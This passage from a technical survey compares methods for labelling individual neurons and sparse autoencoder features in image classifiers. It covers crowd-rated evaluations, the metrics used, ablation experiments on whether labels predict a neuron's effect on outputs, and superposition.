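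Oikarinen and colleagues' estimate of the cost saving fell from a factor of 150 in the June 2025 version of their paper to a factor of 40 in the final version. In the June version, they estimated the raters' error rate at 13%, based on five neurons with unambiguous concepts. They reported that importance sampling reduced the number of ratings needed by a factor of about 30 and the Bayesian method by a further factor of about five, which cut the cost from $108,000 to $720. A 40-fold saving still makes the study affordable, but the change shows how much the estimate depends on the few neurons chosen for the test.

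The raters also disagreed with one another a good deal. Their Fleiss's kappa was 0.27 for labels of ResNet-50 neurons and 0.19 for labels of vision transformer neurons, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three of the researchers scored 0.77 when they rated images for the ten test neurons. Careless answers explain part of this gap, but some labels, such as MAIA's "Undetermined Selectivity", were impossible to judge.

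### The ranking from the crowd study

The study covers the last block of a ResNet-50 and a late layer of a ViT-B/16, both trained on ImageNet. To save money, the researchers first scored eight methods automatically, with SigLIP predicting which images show the concept. The five best then went to human raters, who judged labels for 100 random neurons from each network. Every label in this table is a single word or phrase, including those from Linear Explanations, and the scores are average correlations:

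| Method | SigLIP only, ResNet-50 | SigLIP only, ViT | Raters, 5% prior, ResNet-50 | Raters, 5% prior, ViT | Raters, SigLIP prior, ResNet-50 | Raters, SigLIP prior, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations (SigLIP) | 0.241 | 0.297 | 0.126 | 0.102 | 0.180 | 0.245 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.185 | 0.102 | 0.093 | 0.136 | 0.157 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.064 | 0.147 | 0.117 |
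| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.105 | 0.101 | 0.069 | 0.118 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.150 | 0.088 | 0.056 | 0.099 | 0.126 |
| Linear Explanations (Label) | 0.179 | 0.270 | – | – | – | – |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.034 | – | – | – | – |
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.019 | – | – | – | – |

Linear Explanations comes first in every column. According to *Beyond Top Activations*, this is because it is the only method tested that fits its labels to the whole range of activations.

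The size of its lead is less certain, because the SigLIP version of Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP to choose its labels. It clearly beats CLIP-Dissect on both networks when SigLIP supplies the prior. With the 5% prior, its lead over CLIP-Dissect is small and could be due to chance, especially on the ViT (*p* = 0.43, compared with 0.06 on the ResNet-50). It leads INVERT, Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA with either prior.

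In another test, which did not use SigLIP's scores or raters, the researchers took each class in a new dataset and found the ResNet-50 neuron whose label was most similar to the class name. They then measured how well that neuron recognised the class, using AUC. Linear Explanations again did best on all three datasets, but CLIP-Dissect was close behind, scoring 0.763 to Linear Explanations' 0.787 on CIFAR-10 and 0.726 to its 0.727 on Places365.

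The middle of the ranking is also unstable. Describe-and-Dissect ranked above INVERT on the ResNet-50 with the SigLIP prior in the first version of the study, but below it in the final version. The standard errors of 0.01 to 0.02 are too large to separate most of these methods.

MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect did no better than CLIP-Dissect, which is surprising because they can describe concepts outside a fixed list. MAIA produced some of the best individual labels, such as "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature" for one ResNet-50 neuron. But Oikarinen and colleagues found that the two methods' labels were inconsistent in quality and often too specific, because both methods focus on the strongest activations. The test ran MAIA with GPT-4o and Describe-and-Dissect with Llama 3.1 8B, so it may also understate how well these methods work with newer models.

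Labelling the whole ResNet-50 layer on one graphics card takes about five minutes with CLIP-Dissect, one hour with Linear Explanations, 55 hours with Describe-and-Dissect and 255 hours with MAIA. MAIA also costs about $65 in fees per 100 ResNet-50 neurons, including a second attempt for about ten neurons that got no description the first time.

Allowing more than one concept per label changes the scores a great deal. These are again average correlations predicted with SigLIP alone, and where two lengths appear, the second is for the ViT:

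| Method | Concepts per label | ResNet-50 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations (SigLIP) | 4.7 / 1.8 | 0.377 | 0.349 |
| Linear Explanations (Label) | 4.4 / 2.0 | 0.292 | 0.324 |
| INVERT | 3 | 0.234 | 0.110 |
| Clustered Compositional Explanations | 15 | 0.151 | 0.057 |
| Compositional Explanations | 3 | 0.140 | 0.047 |
| Clustered Compositional Explanations | 5 | 0.099 | 0.053 |

Longer labels don't always predict a neuron's activations better. Using three concepts instead of one raised INVERT's score on the ResNet-50 from 0.187 to 0.234, but lowered it on the ViT from 0.134 to 0.110. Fifteen concepts from Broden predicted the ResNet-50's activations less well than a single word from CLIP-Dissect.

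### Why the two studies disagree

CoSy gives CLIP-Dissect and INVERT nearly perfect scores on the ResNet-50 layer for which the crowd study found correlations below 0.2. Most of this gap comes from the metrics. If a concept appears in a share *f* of the images and raises the neuron's average activation by *d* standard deviations, its correlation with the activation is

$$\rho = d\sqrt{f(1-f)}$$

CoSy's MAD estimates *d* but does not take *f* into account. CLIP-Dissect's MAD on this layer is 4.98. For a concept as rare as one ImageNet class (*f* = 0.001), the formula gives a correlation of about 0.16, close to the crowd study's result. The two studies used different neurons, and not every label is that rare, so the close match is partly luck. Still, the calculation shows that a label can have an AUC of 0.95 and account for very little of a neuron's activity.

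The formula also explains why the metrics rank labels differently. A concept ten times as common, with *f* = 0.01, reaches the same correlation with a *d* of only 1.6. CoSy would therefore rank "spaniel" above "dog" for a neuron that responds to all dogs and slightly more to spaniels, while correlation would rank "dog" higher.

The studies disagree about the ViT-B/16, where INVERT beats CLIP-Dissect on both of CoSy's scores but loses to it in every column of the crowd study. This may be because INVERT's AUC favours narrow labels, which correlation penalises. The studies may also have used different neurons within the network, which could explain the difference.

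Results also depend on where a method gets its concepts. The crowd study suggests that Network Dissection did badly because Broden lacks the animal species that late ImageNet neurons respond to, and that it would do better on early layers or scene networks. This fits Oikarinen and Weng's earlier test, in which Network Dissection came close to CLIP-Dissect on a scene network but not on an ImageNet network. Network Dissection was also at a disadvantage on the ViT because the neurons there output only one number per image.

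MILAN also ranks last in the automatic comparison, which requires no image generation, so its low rank doesn't depend on SDXL's ability to illustrate its phrases. But a phrase like "similar patterns" is probably just as hard to match with photographs using SigLIP, so this result isn't independent proof that the descriptions are wrong.

The teams running these comparisons had also built some of the methods. Three of the researchers behind CoSy, including Kopf and Bykov, had worked on INVERT. Oikarinen and Weng had built CLIP-Dissect and Linear Explanations, and had helped build Describe-and-Dissect. Each team's own method came first on at least one measure, as LINE did when Zaigrajew and colleagues tested it. This need not reflect favouritism, because researchers who think a label should separate images by AUC will build a method that maximises AUC and evaluate labels by AUC. Some results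 also went against the teams' own methods. CLIP-Dissect beat INVERT on most of CoSy's MAD scores, and Describe-and-Dissect did poorly in the crowd study.

### How the probing images affect a comparison

Kopf and colleagues chose labels with 50,000 training images and used separate validation images as controls. In the crowd study, Oikarinen and colleagues used ImageNet's validation images both to choose most of the labels and to score them, although they recommend separate sets in their work on metrics. This overlap should help Linear Explanations most, since its search maximises nearly the same quantity that the score measures.

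A different probing set could also have produced different labels, as Yan and colleagues' resampling experiment showed for CLIP-Dissect. Averaging over 100 neurons should smooth out much of this variation, so it matters less for ranking methods than for a user who relies on a single neuron's label.

### How much of a neuron's activity a label predicts

The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in activation that a label accounts for. The best one-concept labels in the crowd study account for about 3% of the variation on the ResNet-50 and 6% on the ViT, or 1% to 2% with the 5% prior. The longer labels from Linear Explanations account for 14% and 12%, respectively, when SigLIP predicts the activations.

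Rater mistakes and the limit of one concept per label both lower these figures. But for a neuron that responds to two or three unrelated things, the one-concept limit alone would not produce scores this low. If a neuron responds equally to *k* concepts that are rare and equally common, a label that correctly names one of them has a correlation of about 1/√*k*. That is 0.71 for two concepts, 0.5 for four, and 0.18 for about 30. Either many of the labels are wrong, or the activations of the ResNet-50's neurons vary a great deal in ways that no short list of concepts captures. The researchers lean towards the second explanation, because these neurons are active on a large share of images and often respond to unrelated things. Neuron 108, for example, responds to trains and invertebrates.

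Some neurons fit their labels much better than average. The researchers found no very high correlations in the ResNet-50, but several ViT neurons had labels with correlations above 0.5. One of these, neuron 2187, seems to activate only for Alpine ibexes and mountain goats.

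## Whether a label tells us what a neuron does to the output

A label such as "snow" describes which images activate a neuron. The neuron may not help the network recognise ski resorts, or affect the network's answer at all. The neuron's effect depends on what the later layers do with its activation, and none of the labelling methods described so far uses those layers to choose a label.

The gap is easiest to see in the last hidden layer of a classifier. The score of class *c* for an image *x* is usually a weighted sum of that layer's activations:

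$$z_c(x) = b_c + \sum_k W_{c,k}\, a_k(x)$$

Here *a*ₖ(*x*) is the activation of neuron *k*, *W*_{c,k} is the weight connecting it to the class, and *b*_c is a constant. The product *W*_{c,k} *a*ₖ(*x*) is the neuron's contribution. Setting the neuron to zero, which is called ablation, subtracts exactly this amount from the score.

Suppose two neurons have an activation of 2 for pictures of snow and 0 for everything else, so both are correctly labelled "snow". If their weights to the class "ski resort" are 0.5 and −0.5, a picture of snow makes one neuron raise the class's score by 1 and the other lower it by 1. A third snow neuron with a weight of 0 would have no effect on that score.

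Editing an image doesn't show what a neuron does to the output. When Zaigrajew and colleagues erased a steam train from a photograph, they showed only what had caused a neuron to activate. According to *What is Missing?* (2026), feature visualization, which generates images that maximise a neuron's activation, also considers only the causal path from the input to the chosen neuron. It therefore doesn't show the neuron's effect on the output either.

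### Selective neurons and overall performance

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether neurons that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured a neuron's class selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where μ_max is its average activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest its average for all other classes. The index is 1 for a neuron that is active for only one class and 0 for one that is equally active for all of them. They then set each neuron to zero and recorded how much the network's loss, a measure of its error, changed on test images.

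In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, the correlation between neurons' selectivity and importance was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so more selective neurons tended to matter less. Almost all of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed none. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing selective neurons was also no more harmful than removing others.

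Morcos and colleagues also found that networks which generalise well depend less on individual neurons. They concluded that studying highly selective neurons may be misleading, and that such neurons may even harm performance.

This is a serious challenge to neuron labelling, but class selectivity isn't the same as having a clear label. A CIFAR-10 neuron that responds equally to cats, dogs, deer and horses, and to nothing else, has μ_max = 1 and μ_rest = 3/9, so its selectivity is only 0.5. Yet the label "hoofed or pet mammal" would describe its responses to these images perfectly. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they measured selectivity only for classes.

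### Damage to single classes

Overall accuracy can also hide large effects on a few classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed neurons one at a time from AlexNet and ResNet-18 classifiers and measured the accuracy for each class. In the AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, removing a neuron that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms.

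The overall figure is the average over 365 classes, so these two drops together lower it by only 38/365, or about 0.1 points. Removing another neuron, which responds to waterfalls, cut accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

More than half of the neurons in conv5 caused accuracy to drop by over 10 points in at least one class. Taking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the drop somewhat, because some class will do worse by chance. But each class had 200 test images, so a 10-point drop is a net loss of 20 correct answers. The classes with the largest drops also matched what the neurons respond to, at least in the published examples.

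Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing class-selective neurons reduces overall accuracy only slightly. However, a neuron's class selectivity predicted well how much accuracy fell on the worst-affected class. Its highest IoU with any Broden concept predicted this less well, perhaps because a concept such as "bed" contributes to several classes.

Removing neurons individually can still understate their importance. If six neurons detect lamps, the other five may make up for the loss of one. Zhou and colleagues instead removed neurons cumulatively, each time choosing the one whose loss most reduced accuracy on a given class. Ten removals lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 percentage points on average, while removing random neurons made almost no difference.

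Bau and colleagues found the same pattern in the VGG-16 scene classifier that they had labelled using a segmentation model. For each class, they ranked the 512 neurons of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced the network's ability to tell that class from the others. They ranked the neurons on training images and measured the effect of removing groups of them on separate images. For "ski resort", the results were:

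| Neurons removed | Ski resort against other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important neurons detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. Across all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important neurons for a class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, close to chance. The neurons with the highest IoU tended to be important to many classes.

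These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues, since removing 20 neurons lowered overall accuracy by only 0.7 points. The results also show that labels can help explain a network's decisions. But Bau and colleagues chose the neurons by how much damage removing them did, and looked at the labels afterwards. Someone with only the list of labels might have picked "snow" for ski resorts, but probably not "house", and wouldn't have known which of several snow neurons mattered.

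Bau and colleagues found further evidence by attacking the classifier. They changed a photograph of a ski resort imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a bedroom. The change lowered the activations of the snow, mountain, house and tree neurons and raised those of the bed, head and sofa neurons. Over 1,000 attacked images, the neurons whose activations changed most were the ones most important to the original class and the false one.

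### Removing trees and adding doors

Bau and colleagues chose neurons by label in a network that generates pictures of churches. They found the 20 neurons, out of 512 in one layer, whose active regions best matched trees in the generated pictures. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% over 10,000 pictures. Buildings stayed much the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. General damage to the network would be unlikely to have such a specific effect.

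Forcing 20 "door" neurons to a high activation at chosen positions made doors appear on buildings, in a size and style that suited the building, but almost never in trees or in the sky. The label "door" therefore predicted the effect only where a door would fit the rest of the picture.

This is better evidence than the ski-resort experiment that labels predict effects, but a generator is a favourable case. Its neurons are active before the picture exists, and their labels came from comparing those activations with the finished picture, so the labels already described the output. In a classifier, the label comes from the input, and the output is a class name that may have no obvious connection with the label.

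### What MILAN's descriptions were used for

In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN, which generates descriptions with a trained captioning model, in three experiments on whole networks.

In the first experiment, the researchers described every neuron in the main layers of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and ranked the neurons by properties of their descriptions, such as the number of nouns or adjectives. They removed neurons in that order, 2% at a time, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing neurons in five random orders. Accuracy fell faster than with random removal when they started with neurons whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions. It fell more slowly when they started with neurons whose descriptions combined very different things, such as animals and vehicles.

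The random orders show that the number of neurons removed can't explain these differences, but the neurons' layers might. Neurons described with adjectives were most common in the early layers, and neurons whose descriptions contained dissimilar words were most common in the late ones. Morcos and colleagues had found that ablation does more harm in early layers, whatever the neurons respond to. Comparing neurons within the same layer would separate the effect of the layer from any effect of what the descriptions capture.

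In the second experiment, Hernandez and colleagues looked for face detectors in networks trained on photographs with faces blurred to protect privacy. They searched MILAN's descriptions for words such as "face", "nose" and "eyes", then inspected the matching neurons by hand. They found 142 face neurons in 12 networks trained on blurred photographs, compared with 213 in networks trained on the originals, so blurring reduced the number of face detectors by a third but didn't prevent them from forming. Several of the 142 seemed to respond more strongly to women's faces or Asian faces. The experiment shows what activates these neurons, but not whether faces influence the networks' answers, because Hernandez and colleagues didn't remove the neurons.

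The third experiment did change a network's answers. Hernandez and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ten ImageNet classes, with 1,000 pictures each, and printed the correct class name in the corner of half the pictures. The network was 58.8% accurate on test pictures with a random, usually wrong class name in the corner, and 69.9% accurate on pictures without misleading text.

Of the 1,024 neurons they examined, 300 had descriptions containing "text", "word" or "letter". They removed these one at a time, starting with the neurons that did the least harm on ordinary validation pictures when removed individually. After 13 removals, accuracy on the misleading pictures had risen by 4.9 points, closing 44% of the gap.

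As a control, all the neurons were ranked in the same way, regardless of their descriptions, and removed in that order. Accuracy rose by less than one point. The descriptions therefore helped to find the right neurons to remove, and the earlier improvement didn't come just from removing neurons the network could do without.

The 4.9-point gain is somewhat optimistic because Hernandez and colleagues chose the stopping point by looking at results on the misleading pictures, which nobody would have in practice. When they used only the validation pictures to decide when to stop, they removed eight neurons and gained 3.1 points, or about 31 more correct answers per 1,000.

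The description "text" was not enough to establish what a neuron contributes, since the method needed an ablation test to decide which of the 300 neurons to remove. That test may have limited the gain, because half of the training pictures had correct captions and the validation pictures came from the same mixture. A neuron that the network used heavily to read captions would have looked important in the test and stayed in the network.

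### Labels, weights and predicted classes

Oikarinen and Weng compared labels with output weights. They labelled the 2,048 neurons in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 with CLIP-Dissect, which picks labels by matching activations with CLIP's scores. Each neuron has a weight to each of 1,000 classes, giving about two million neuron-class pairs. For each pair, they used a sentence encoder to measure how similar the neuron's label was to the class name.

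Similarity and weight had a correlation of 0.120 over all pairs and 0.258 over the 50,000 largest weights. Both are extremely unlikely to be due to chance, but with so many pairs the same would be true of even a tiny correlation. A correlation of 0.120 accounts for 1.4% of the variation, and 0.258 for about 7%. Similar concepts do tend to have larger weights between them, but knowing the labels helps little in predicting any particular weight. The correlation might be higher if the labels were more accurate.

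In a second analysis, they tried to predict an image's class from one neuron's label. For each image, they found the neuron with the largest contribution *W*_{c,k} *a*ₖ(*x*) to the class *c* the network had chosen. They then predicted the class whose name was most similar to that neuron's label.

| Source of the label | Images whose class was predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 10.28% |
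| Network Dissection | 3.36% |
| MILAN | 2.31% |

Guessing would be right for 0.1% of images, so all three sets of labels carry some information about the output. CLIP-Dissect's larger vocabulary probably explains part of its lead over Network Dissection here too.

A correct label can still lead to a wrong prediction. If "snow" is the correct label for the neuron that contributes most to "ski", the most similar class name could be "snowmobile" or "snowplough". Oikarinen and Weng similarly expected low accuracy because the neuron with the largest contribution often has a different role from the class. The test is useful for comparing methods, but it can't measure how many labels are correct.

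### Measuring and describing the effect itself

More recent work measures a neuron's effect separately from its selectivity. In the master's thesis *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, Bocini (2025) studied ten neurons in the last convolutional block of a CLIP image encoder, each with a known concept such as fire, sailboats or mushrooms. Bocini measured selectivity by how well a neuron's activations separated pictures with the concept from pictures without it, on a scale where 0.5 means no separation. All ten neurons scored 0.999 or 1.000.

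Bocini measured each neuron's causal impact by setting its activation to zero and by doubling it, using about 30 pictures of the neuron's concept. The impact score is 1 − *e*^(−*m*), where *m* is the average distance that CLIP's output vector moved, as a share of its length. Scores ranged from 0.084 for the mushroom neuron to 0.310 for one that responds to fashion models, which correspond to average movements of about 9% and 37% of the vector's length.

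Neurons with equally clear labels can differ fourfold in their effect on the output. Bocini chose only highly selective neurons, so the sample can't show whether selectivity and impact are related in general. One caption in the thesis gives the Arabic-text neuron as an example of zero causal impact, but the table lists its impact as 0.207, above the average of 0.187. The impact score measures only how far the output moves, not which pictures or words it moves towards.

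In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) present CODEC, a method that applies a sparse autoencoder to the contributions of hidden neurons. It breaks the network's behaviour down into patterns in which a few neurons act together. Researchers can use these patterns to change the output, or to display the parts of an image that combined to produce it. Melander and colleagues argue that the method reveals causes that activations alone can't. The two snow neurons with opposite weights are a simple example, since they have identical activations but different contributions.

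Contributions are harder to summarise in a label, because a neuron in the last hidden layer of an ImageNet classifier contributes separately to each of 1,000 classes. A label could list the classes the neuron affects most, but class names can mislead too. Hernandez and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to animals and vehicles and strongly influences the classes "amphibian", "hermit crab" and "jeep". When they pasted a military vehicle into a picture, the network classified the image as "amphibian". They present this as an animal class unrelated to the vehicle, but in ImageNet "amphibian" refers to amphibious vehicles.

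## Labelling sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons

If a neuron responds to both trains and invertebrates, no short phrase can describe it well. Some researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second model that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of learned features, and label those features instead of the neurons. They expect the features to be easier to label because of a hypothesis about why neurons respond to unrelated things.

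### Three concepts in two neurons

A layer outputs one number per neuron, but a network may need more concepts than the layer has neurons. It could store the extra ones by giving each concept its own pattern of activation across several neurons. Researchers call this superposition. Suppose, for example, that a layer with two neurons has to represent dogs, cars and flutes:

| Picture | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
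|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 1 |
| Flute | 1 | 1 |
| None of these | 0 | 0 |

Later layers can distinguish all four pictures, but neuron 1 responds to both dogs and flutes, and neuron 2 responds to both cars and flutes. If dogs, cars and flutes are equally common, "dog" has an IoU of only 0.5 as a label for neuron 1, and few words cover dogs and flutes but nothing else.

Concepts stored in superposition can interfere with each other. A picture of a dog in a car would activate both neurons, as a flute does. This matters little if the concepts rarely appear together. Interference is also weaker in a layer with hundreds of neurons, which has room for a great many patterns that hardly overlap.

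Superposition is compatible with Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment, which tested only random directions.

### Do larger networks have clearer neurons?

If neurons respond to several things because there are too few of them, larger networks might have clearer neurons. Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this on nine vision models in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They measured how well people could understand neurons with the two most common interpretability methods. Neither model size nor training set size made a difference, and the newest models seemed even less interpretable than older ones.

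This doesn't refute superposition, since a larger network may also learn more concepts. The experiment didn't test natural-language labels. Oikarinen and colleagues classify its score as close to an AUC that ranks images by the explanation. That kind of AUC often fails to penalise explanations that are too broad.

Two later studies of labels don't settle the question or overturn the 2023 result, because neither varied network size alone. In Oikarinen and Weng's tests of Linear Explanations, the labels fitted the larger of two vision transformers less well, but that transformer also divides images into larger patches. The later crowd study compared a ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, and which network had the better labels depended on how the researchers corrected for raters' mistakes.

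### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer

Let *x* be the list of a layer's activations for a picture, or for one patch of it. An SAE has an encoder, which turns *x* into a longer list of features *z*, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild *x* from them:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the weights to minimise

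$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises active features, so the SAE learns to describe each picture with only a few of them. Some versions drop this penalty and keep only the *K* largest features.

In the example, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ as the two neurons' activations, an SAE could learn these features:

$$z_{\text{dog}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_1 - n_2), \quad z_{\text{car}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_2 - n_1), \quad z_{\text{flute}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(n_1 + n_2 - 1)$$

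The decoder multiplies the three feature activations by the patterns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) and adds the results. For a flute, only the third feature is active, so the decoder returns (1, 1). "Dog" is now a perfect label for the first feature on these pictures. But the dog in a car also activates only the flute feature, because the SAE receives only the two activations, which are the same as for a flute.

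Like a neuron, an SAE feature outputs one number per picture, or a map of numbers if the SAE runs on every patch, so the methods for labelling neurons also work on features. Oikarinen and colleagues designed their framework for anything that outputs a single number for an input, and Bouanani and colleagues labelled neurons and SAE features with the same methods.

### Comparisons with neurons

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison between SAE features and neurons in vision. They trained SAEs on CLIP and concluded that the features are better suited to interpretation and control than the raw neurons. Their monosemanticity score is the average similarity between images, weighted towards images that strongly activate the unit. A high score suggests that the unit responds to one kind of thing.

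But this score doesn't involve a label. A unit that detects stripes might respond to zebras, shirts and pedestrian crossings. These images look quite different overall, so the unit would score low even though "stripes" would be an accurate label.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared trained SAEs with an untrained one and with random activations, and found that the average monosemanticity score hardly changed. They acknowledge that the score was meant for single features, not for whole SAEs. Even so, an average that barely separates trained features from random activations is weak evidence that SAE features are easier to label than neurons.

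Klotz and colleagues instead compared features with human annotations, as Network Dissection does with neurons. They used bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes and everyday scenes with annotated objects. For each concept, they looked for the SAE feature whose activity best matched the annotations, as measured by F1. Trained SAEs scored clearly higher than untrained ones.

They also trained a linear probe for each attribute by fitting a weighted sum of the network's own activations to the human annotations. All the SAEs scored well below the probes. The layer therefore contains information about these attributes that the SAEs don't isolate in single features or small groups of features.

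The case for SAEs is stronger outside vision. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) cites three studies of language and protein models that found SAE features more interpretable than neurons. For vision, the results above don't establish that features get more accurate or more specific labels. A fair test would label the neurons and SAE features of one layer with the same method, then score both by correlation or IoU on the same held-out images. It would also need to sample features at random, because an SAE with thousands of features will have some good ones by chance.

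### How accurate the labels on features are

Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the simulation test that OpenAI introduced for language models. They divided each image into a 4-by-4 grid and had a captioning model describe every tile. They then gave a language model the captions and activations for five of the ten images that activated a feature most strongly, and it generated a label. The language model used the label and the captions to predict the feature's activation on the tiles of ten other images, five strongly activating and five random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

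They tested three types of SAE on three image encoders and three sets of photographs. Averaged over those nine combinations, their results are:

| Type of SAE | Share of features active at once | Label correlation | Monosemanticity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla (penalty on active features) | 50% | 0.26 | 0.040 |
| TopK (fixed number of active features) | 20% | 0.08 | 0.022 |
| Matching pursuit (features chosen one by one) | 0.8% | 0.35 | 0.006 |

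The matching-pursuit SAEs rank first by label correlation but last by monosemanticity score. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure can verify that SAE features are interpretable. Label correlation is more relevant here because it tests an actual label, but half of its images are those that activate the feature most strongly and the rest are random. This sampling lets overly broad labels pass.

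Chiaburu and colleagues point out that a low correlation could also come from poor captions or a weak language model. When they shuffled the captions, one SAE's score fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the captions carry useful information. Their user study gives only limited support. Sixteen people described two features and predicted their activations, and their scores on 14 images correlated with the model's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The vanilla SAEs were also hardly sparse, with half of their features active at once, so the results may not generalize well to SAEs that use only a few features at a time.

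Two studies of multimodal models (language models that also take images) report higher scores with a simpler check. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini up to five image-text pairs that strongly activate a feature, and the model wrote a one-sentence description. It then judged which samples fitted the description in a new set that mixed samples that activated the feature with random ones. The F1-score of these judgements was 0.8 for "facing direction relations" and 0.7 for "top of relations". Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) later used the same check in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*.

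These are scores for a few published examples, not averages over all features. Naghashyar and colleagues call F1 a "lightweight proxy" for confidence in a description, and they also reviewed the descriptions by hand. Broad labels can score well on F1. For example, "spatial relations" would fit every sample about facing direction and lose points only for the random samples it also fit.

### Features depend on the SAE's size and training

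A network has a fixed set of neurons, but its SAE features depend on how the SAE is trained. A larger SAE may have features for several dog breeds where a smaller one has a single "dog" feature, so a label that fits a feature in one SAE may not fit any feature in another.

One reply is that dividing a concept more finely isn't wrong, and that several features can be read together. Klotz and colleagues allowed up to three features to represent a concept, and counted the concept as present if any of them was active. This matched the annotations better than single features did for every type of SAE. This rule suits a concept that is split into kinds, such as breeds. It works less well for their own example, in which "striped belly" is split into one feature for stripes and one for bellies, because that concept requires both features to be active.

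Larger SAEs can also get worse in ways that splitting doesn't explain. Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one thing in a photograph, such as giving a bird a striped belly instead of a plain one. The features matched to "striped" should then switch on, and those matched to "plain" should switch off. If Δ_add and Δ_rem are the average changes for the added and the removed attribute, the score is

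$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

The score on edited pictures is 2 if the features always respond correctly to the edits and 0 if they ignore them. As the TopK SAEs for bird photographs grew to 2,048 features, they matched the annotations increasingly well, but this score peaked early and then fell sharply. The extra matches were therefore probably due to things that merely occur together with the attributes. Other types of SAE held up better, and Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes.

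Features can also change from one training run to the next. Chiaburu and colleagues cite several studies that found SAE features fragile or unreliable. Batra and colleagues found more stability when they retrained SAEs for eight layers of a multimodal model with a different random seed and data order. The directions of corresponding features had an average cosine similarity of 0.93. But both runs started from the same SAE, already trained on the underlying language model, so they were likely to end up similar.

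When Batra and colleagues trained an SAE from random weights on another multimodal model, their method for finding spatial features failed. Its ten highest-ranked features were active on every sample in a spatial reasoning test, and removing them had almost no effect. An SAE's starting weights therefore affect which features researchers find.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

An SAE reconstructs activations only approximately. Chiaburu and colleagues' SAEs explained between 89% and 99% of the variation in the activations. Naghashyar and colleagues' SAEs left an average of 3.2% unexplained when trained on images and text together, and 0.5% when trained on the text positions alone.

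More concepts may be missing than these percentages suggest. A concept that appears in a share *f* of images and shifts the activations by *d* along some direction contributes *d*²*f*(1 − *f*) to the variation. For the same *d*, a concept in 0.1% of images contributes about 1/250 as much as one in half of them. An SAE could therefore miss many rare concepts and still reconstruct 99% of the variation.

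Researchers can label the features an SAE finds even if its reconstruction is incomplete. The labels also lose far more information than the SAE does. One of Chiaburu and colleagues' vanilla SAEs reconstructed 97% of the variation in activations for bird photographs, but its labels had an average correlation of 0.35 with the features' activations. A correlation of 0.35 corresponds to about 12% of a feature's variation.

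### Does the label describe the network or the SAE?

A more fundamental objection is that training rewards an SAE for using few features, whether or not the network uses the same ones. A clean label could therefore describe a pattern that the SAE picked out but that later layers do not use. Chiaburu and colleagues argue that even a sparse and accurate reconstruction does not guarantee that the features match human concepts.

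Researchers can test this by changing the network. Each feature has a direction *v* in the layer's own activations, given by the decoder. With *v* scaled to length 1, Batra and colleagues removed it from the activations *y* by computing

$$y \leftarrow y - (y^{\top}v)\,v$$

They did this at every layer, but only at the text positions, and then asked the model yes-or-no questions about spatial relations in photographs. Removing a feature for "above" lowered accuracy on questions about that relation by 15.5 points and accuracy on general questions about images by 0.1 points. Across three multimodal models, removing one of the top spatial features lowered accuracy on the relevant questions by 10 to 15 points on average. Removing random features in one of these models lowered accuracy by 0.5 points.

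This is good evidence that the network uses these directions, and that what activates a feature can predict what removing it will damage. The size of the effect is less certain. Batra and colleagues rank features by this same drop in accuracy and list the top ones, so a typical feature probably matters less. They also built each feature's test questions from the samples that activate it most. Because directions in superposition overlap, removing one can also remove part of another concept.
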